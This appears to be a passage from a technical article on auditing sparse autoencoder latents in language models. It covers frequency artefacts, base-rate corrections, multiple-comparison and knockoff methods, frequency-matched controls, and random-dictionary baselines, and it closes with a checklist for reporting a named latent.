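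Their solution starts from the SAE's output and adjusts the weight θ of each latent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

The first term is the model's loss on the task when the weighted sum of latents replaces the task vector. The second is a sparsity penalty, so latents that don't help the model do the task tend to drop out. This removed 50–80% of the active latents without weakening the vector's effect. One of the remaining latents was active on the "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite. The dictionary already contained such latents, as the selection claim predicts, and ranking latents by their effect on the task identified them.

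Most of these latents improved only one task when Kharlapenko and colleagues steered with them. The main exception was a latent for translation out of English, which several translation tasks shared. It needed a second latent to specify the language.

They also ran a cross-task ablation on Gemma-1 2B. For each task, they switched off the most important latents until only 30% of the model's performance on it remained, then tested the model on the other tasks. Performance dropped mainly on the target task, except when another task was closely related to it, as with two translation tasks.

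This complements Li and Subramani's experiment. Their six tasks mostly have distinct formats, so a latent for a format could look task-specific. Kharlapenko and colleagues' prompts all use the same list of pairs and arrows, so switching off a latent for the format should hurt performance on every task. However, their tasks are very simple, and they searched only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18.

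### What switching latents off can miss

Li and Subramani added the SAE's reconstruction error back at every layer so that the model behaved normally before they ablated any latents, and they held the error fixed during the ablation. At layer 22, the error contained 53% of the variance on their prompts. Any information about the answer in the error survives the ablation, which could make a circuit look less important than it is.

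They also measured the gap for SAE latents on only one model. They tried larger dictionaries, with about 65,000 latents per layer, on three of the tasks, and checked whether the same latents recurred and whether the latents mattered, but not whether they were specific to one task.

Another difficulty is that latents can substitute for each other. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, using latents tied to a single word and its variants. They switched off one latent at a time and measured how much the model's score for the word fell, compared with switching off random latents of similar strength. Switching off the word's own latent lowered the score significantly more in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE.

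Latents for very common kinds of word had some of the largest effects. Switching off a latent noticeably changed the score for 58% of number latents and 38% of latents for function words such as "the", but only 13% of latents for ordinary nouns. Generic latents can clearly affect the score, then. But a latent for "wait" could be necessary for predicting the word "wait" and still have no part in backtracking.

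Cho and colleagues also checked whether the rest of the layer made up for the missing latent. They ranked all words by how strongly the layer's activation pointed to each, and counted a latent as replaceable if its word stayed within about twice its original rank. In LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama models, 96–98% of the latents were replaceable. In Gemma Scope, 62–71% were replaceable on the two Gemma 2 models and 91% on a Gemma 3 model. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how the SAEs were trained, but the different language models could also explain it.

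If two latents carry the same signal and the model needs only one, switching off either one alone has no effect, so a test that switches off one latent at a time would dismiss both. Switching off a whole circuit avoids this problem only if the circuit includes both. Under Li and Subramani's rule, two interchangeable latents that each rank highly on 40% of prompts would both miss the cut-off, even though the model relies on one or the other for 80% of prompts.

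## Tests that separate frequency artefacts from findings

Switching latents off takes many runs of the model. A latent can become a candidate just because it is often active, and checks that need less computation can remove many such latents first. Suppose the researcher from the earlier examples has ranked 16,384 latents and found a candidate for arithmetic. It is active on 90% of the documents in her arithmetic set and 20% of those in her background set, a difference of 70 percentage points. Before she calls it an arithmetic latent, she needs to rule out several more ordinary explanations for that difference.

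### Base rates

If her two sets are the same size, 82% of the documents that activate the candidate involve arithmetic. Arithmetic is much rarer in ordinary text. If 1% of documents involve it, then out of 100,000 documents, the candidate would be active on 900 of the 1,000 with arithmetic and 19,800 of the 99,000 without. Only about 4% of the documents that activate it would then involve arithmetic. That share would reach 50% only if the candidate were active on at most 0.9% of the documents without arithmetic.

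Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, correct for base rates with the score

$$\frac{r-p}{1-p}$$

where r is the share of the examples activating the latent that contain the concept, and p is the share of all examples that contain it. A latent that is active only when the concept is present scores 1, and an unrelated latent scores 0 on average. The candidate scores 0.64 on the contrast set but 0.03 on ordinary text, so the correction helps only if the examples have a realistic mix.

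A low score makes "arithmetic latent" a misleading name, but the model may still use the latent for arithmetic, as it might use a latent for digits. A high score doesn't show that the model uses the latent for arithmetic, because a latent for the word "plus" could score high without contributing to addition. To check for this, the researcher can restrict the background to text that contains "plus".

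*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports a similar test on a model that predicts protein structure from chains of amino acids. Four latents seemed to mark zinc-binding sites. These sites are mostly the amino acids histidine and cysteine, so a latent active on every histidine and cysteine would look like a zinc detector. When Jedryszek and Crook counted only histidines and cysteines, zinc-binding sites were still 6 to 13 times as common where the latents were active.

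### Multiple comparisons

A test with a 1% threshold passes about 1% of unrelated latents by chance. If none of the 16,384 latents has a real link to arithmetic, about 164 will pass. If 400 pass, chance could account for roughly 160 of them.

The researcher could divide the threshold by the number of latents, which lowers it to about 6 in 10 million. This keeps the risk of even one false pass below 1%, but makes it difficult for rare latents to pass. Suppose a latent is active on 15 arithmetic documents and no background documents. If the two sets are the same size, an unrelated latent would show that pattern about once in 33,000 tries, which is still too often to meet the threshold.

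Testing the 164 latents again on new documents is less strict, and only one or two would pass by chance. Another option is to repeat the whole search many times, each time shuffling which documents are labelled as involving arithmetic, and record the best score from each search. The candidate should beat nearly all of these scores. Shuffling also accounts for latents that tend to be active together, since it leaves their activations unchanged.

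These corrections deal only with chance. Suppose the arithmetic documents are ten times as long as the others. If activations are independent, an unrelated latent that is active on 20% of the background documents will be active on

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

of the arithmetic documents. That is almost exactly the candidate's record, and it would hold up on new documents with the same difference in length.

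### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, handles multiple comparisons with Model-X knockoffs, a method from statistics. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the share of selected latents that have no real link to the label, averaged over repeated uses of the method. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate an artificial copy of every latent, called a knockoff, without looking at the labels. The copies should have the same correlations with each other and with the other latents as the originals do.
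2. Train one classifier to predict the label from all the latents and all the copies together.
3. For each latent j, subtract the size of the copy's weight from the size of the latent's own weight: $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$.
4. Find the smallest threshold t that satisfies the condition below, and keep the latents with $W_j \ge t$.

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

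Here # means "the number of", and q is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. An unrelated latent is equally likely to get a larger or smaller weight than its copy. The number of latents with weights at least t below their copies' therefore estimates how many unrelated latents have weights at least t above their copies'.

Enkhbayar looked for latents linked to positive or negative sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using Pythia-70M, a very small research model. The SAE had 32,768 latents, but this version of the method needs more examples than latents, so he tested only the 512 with the highest mean activation. With q at 0.1, the method selected 129 latents. The condition in step 4 implies that at most 11 latents scored below their copies by at least the threshold.

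Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because a latent can also fail when the sample is too small, or when another latent carries the same information and is given the weight in the classifier instead.

The guarantee also depends on how well the copies imitate the originals. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, which almost never produces an exact zero, but one of the selected latents is zero on 95% of the sentences. Its copy would look very different, so comparing their weights might no longer be fair.

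Choosing the 512 latents by mean activation before the test favours common ones. Seven of the ten highest-ranked latents are active on more than half of the sentences, and the first is active on 74%. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this filter may miss rare but important latents. Knockoffs also can't separate a cue from the behaviour it accompanies, because the cue does predict the label.

### Frequency-matched control latents

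To test whether frequency or document length explains why her candidate latent is active on 90% of the arithmetic documents, the researcher can compare it with, say, 100 other latents from the same dictionary that are active on 18% to 22% of the background documents. If these controls are active on about 89% of the arithmetic documents, the candidate is unremarkable. If they average 25% and none exceeds 60%, neither frequency nor length explains the candidate's 90% well.

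A researcher testing whether a latent is specific to arithmetic should compare it with control latents matched on background frequency alone. If she also matched them on frequency in the arithmetic documents, the controls would have the same difference in frequency between the two sets of documents as the candidate, and the comparison couldn't distinguish them. Even with the right controls, the test can't rule out a latent that only responds to the word "plus", because its frequency would also rise much more in arithmetic documents than that of the controls.

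Frequency-matched controls also work for other measurements. Hoang and colleagues used them when they switched latents off. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used them to check whether paired latents from SAEs with different random starting points were the same. The activations of the paired latents had a median correlation of 0.90. For a random latent of similar frequency it was at most 0.03, so the agreement was not just a result of both latents being active about equally often.

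Matching can also test a claim about a whole group of latents. Zhang and Wang ranked latents by their average share of the total activation. They then tested whether a language model, given a description of a latent, could order three texts by how strongly they activated it. The top quarter of latents did slightly worse than the rest, but they were also active more often, which might have explained the gap.

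Zhang and Wang therefore paired each latent in the top quarter with one from the rest of the same dictionary, allowing a limited difference in how the two ranked by frequency:

| Largest difference allowed in frequency rank | Pairs kept | Remaining frequency imbalance (standard deviations) | Accuracy gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.72 | 1.59 |
| 20 percentile points | 86% | 0.17 | 2.00 |
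| 10 percentile points | 70% | 0.08 | 2.07 |
| 5 percentile points | 55% | 0.03 | 2.45 |

If frequency had caused the gap, matching should have shrunk it. In the main analysis, which used the 10-point limit, the gap instead grew from 1.6 to 2.1 points. The growth may be due to chance, since the 95% intervals overlap heavily (0.9 to 2.3 before matching and 1.1 to 3.1 after). Matching also dropped 30% of the latents in the top quarter because they had no partner. These were probably the most common latents, so the result may not apply to them. Zhang and Wang add that latents of equal frequency can differ in what they respond to, such as grammar, position or subject matter.

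### When matching hides a difference

Matching on frequency can also conceal a real effect. Jedryszek and Crook tested whether latents are easier to interpret if they reappear in SAEs trained from different random starting points. They first compared the most and least stable latents, matched for activation frequency, and found no difference. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency range where almost no latent was clearly interpretable, so the comparison could hardly have detected an effect of stability.

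Jedryszek and Crook then sampled latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency. In this range, 9 of the 17 stable latents passed their interpretability test, compared with 8 of the other 124. They caution that they chose the range knowing where stability seemed to help, so the contrast may be exaggerated.

A researcher who finds no difference between matched groups should check what fraction of latents in the matched range pass the test at all. If only 2% do, each group of 50 will contain about one passing latent, and even a large effect would be hard to detect. Repeating the comparison separately for rare, intermediate and common latents reveals this problem.

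However, stability is a poor requirement for keeping a latent. All four zinc latents fell below Jedryszek and Crook's stability cut-off, although the protein annotations supported them. Stability also depends on the SAE's settings. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, about 64% of latents were stable in an SAE with 64 active latents per token, but only about 3% were stable in one with 256.

### Checking the description

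A candidate that passes these checks may still have a wrong description, and base rates can distort tests of descriptions too. Zhang and Wang discuss a latent that is active on about one token in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing none that activate it. In such a sample, any description that leads to the prediction "not active" for every token will look perfect.

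Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive tokens avoids this problem but hides how many false alarms a description would produce on ordinary text. If the description is right for 90% of each kind of token, fewer than one in 1,000 of the tokens it picks out in ordinary text would activate this latent.

Some tests also give latents high scores for detecting simple cues. Jedryszek and Crook showed a language model five stretches of protein, four of which activated a latent, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model was right 34.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But a simple rule based only on which amino acids the latent had marked was right 36.3% of the time. The test therefore mostly measured whether a latent responded to one kind of amino acid. A test for more abstract features in text should use an odd one out that contains the same words as the others.

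A description can also be broader than the latent. A latent labelled "harmful requests" may be active only on certain harmful requests. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests for this by giving a language model 15 text samples that activated a latent and having it write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts. People compared a sample of the new texts that didn't activate the latent with the originals and rated 79% of the sample "indistinguishable", so bad imitations don't explain most of the failures.

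Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Dictionaries of different sizes may contain different mixes of rare and common latents, so the researchers checked whether frequency explained the decline. They reweighted each dictionary's latents so that its frequency distribution matched the average across all the dictionaries.

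Reweighting dictionaries to the same share of rare latents would remove a frequency artefact, as an invented example shows. Suppose rare latents have a sensitivity of 0.80 and common ones 0.95 at any dictionary size, and that rare latents make up 20% of a small dictionary and 60% of a large one. Average sensitivity is then 0.92 in the small dictionary and 0.86 in the large one, which makes it look as if increasing dictionary size lowers sensitivity. Reweighting both dictionaries to 40% rare latents makes both averages 0.89.

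In the real data the decline remained after reweighting, so differences in frequency don't explain it. Frequency was also only weakly correlated with sensitivity (−0.06) in the million-latent dictionary the researchers examined most closely. Reweighting uses every latent in the analysis, while matching drops those without a partner. But reweighting can't make up for the many rare latents the researchers had to exclude beforehand.

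### Dictionaries with random parts

A candidate might pass all these checks without showing that the SAE learned anything from the language model. With tens of thousands of latents, even a dictionary with random parts will contain some that track a given concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B by comparing ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

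- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps the random direction it started with, but training can still change when it is active.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines come close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The editing test changes one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same. Sparse probing is the most relevant to the candidate because it starts with a contrast set. For each concept, it picks the latent with the largest difference in mean activation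 between positive and negative examples, then measures how well that latent alone classifies them.

The baseline figures for probing and editing come from different versions, and no single version does equally well on both. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents per token:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
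| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across 30 comparisons on two language models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The other comparisons don't show that the versions are equally good, because each uses only three training runs. The best baselines are close to the fully trained SAE, but these results don't support calling them equivalent.

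The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to that starting point, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in this model. But this freedom can't fully explain the editing score, which fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95.

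Korznikov and colleagues also consider the objection that SAEs may represent concepts with groups of latents, which would make it unfair to test one at a time. With five latents per concept, the fully trained SAE scored 0.85 on probing and the best baseline scored 0.80, a wider gap than with one latent. They still regard the advantage as marginal. However, the wider gap gives the objection some support and suggests that a frozen baseline is harder to beat with single latents than with small groups.

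If a dictionary with a frozen random decoder contains an equally good arithmetic latent, the candidate's high score is not evidence that training discovered a feature of the language model. The candidate may still help researchers find documents that involve arithmetic. But a latent can be active at the right times even if its decoder direction is random, so researchers would need other evidence, such as the effect of switching the candidate off, before making claims about how the model does arithmetic.

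If the candidate clearly beats the best frozen latent, the case for it is stronger, although a cue latent could also beat it. The result can also depend on the task. In the matching experiments by Yang and colleagues, for example, a random dictionary did much worse than a trained one when both used rarity weighting. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE, so this check takes more compute than the others, but many research groups could run it.

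### The audit in order

The checks that need only stored activations should come first, since they are cheap and can remove candidates before the expensive work starts:

1. Match the two sets of text as closely as possible, cut them to equal lengths, and set some of each aside.
2. Correct for the number of latents searched, then test the survivors on the texts set aside. Drop any that fail.
3. Compare the candidate with latents of similar background frequency. If they score as well, treat its score as a frequency artefact.
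4. Estimate how often the task is present in ordinary text when the candidate is active. If the answer is "rarely", don't name the latent after the task.
5. Insert cue words into unrelated text, and test the candidate on examples of the task that lack those words. If it follows the words, name it after them.
6. Run the same search on a dictionary with random parts. If that produces an equally good latent, don't present the candidate as something the SAE discovered.
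7. Switch the candidate off on this task and on several others. If the damage is similar everywhere, describe it as a latent that many tasks use.

For each latent it names, a paper should report:

- its activation frequency on the task texts, the comparison texts and general text, and whether the count is by token, chunk or document;
- how many latents the search covered, and any filter the researchers applied first;
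- its score on texts that played no part in selecting it, next to the scores of its frequency-matched controls;
- the best score from a dictionary with random parts;
- the effect of switching it off on each task tested, including tasks where nothing happened;
- a random sample of the texts that activate it, as well as the ones that activate it most strongly.
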